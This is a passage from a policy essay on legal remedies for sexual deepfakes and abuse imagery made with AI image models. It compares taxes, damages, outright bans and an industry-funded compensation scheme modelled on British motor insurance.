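Many people would object to putting a price on some of these harms. A tax on smoke lets a factory pollute if it pays. Nobody should be able to make child abuse imagery on those terms, even if the payment exceeded every measurable cost. Calabresi recognised this kind of limit in a 1972 article with Douglas Melamed, which distinguished between rights that others may override by paying compensation, rights that can be taken only with the owner's consent, and rights that nobody may sell. A child's right not to appear in sexual images belongs in the last group.

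This is a decisive objection to a tax that treats abuse imagery as one more taxable harm from image models. It has less force against liability, because an order to pay damages does not make an act lawful. A man who assaults someone can go to prison and also owe the victim money. American law already allows both for images of real abuse. Under a 2018 statute, a person convicted of possessing such images must generally pay each identified victim at least $3,000.

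If a profitable nudification business treats damages as an ordinary expense, compensation can become in effect the price of doing harm. Grave harms therefore need a ban as well as liability.

Victims whose abusers are never found need another source of money. British motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, and hosts and commercial AI services could do the same for victims of sexual deepfakes. A contribution of 1% of Hugging Face's estimated revenue would raise about $1.5 million a year, enough to give 150 people $10,000 each. The contribution would depend on revenue rather than the number of models, so it would not drive out free variants as the flat levy did. But a host would pay the same whether or not it removed abusive adapters, so the fund would give it no new reason to remove them.
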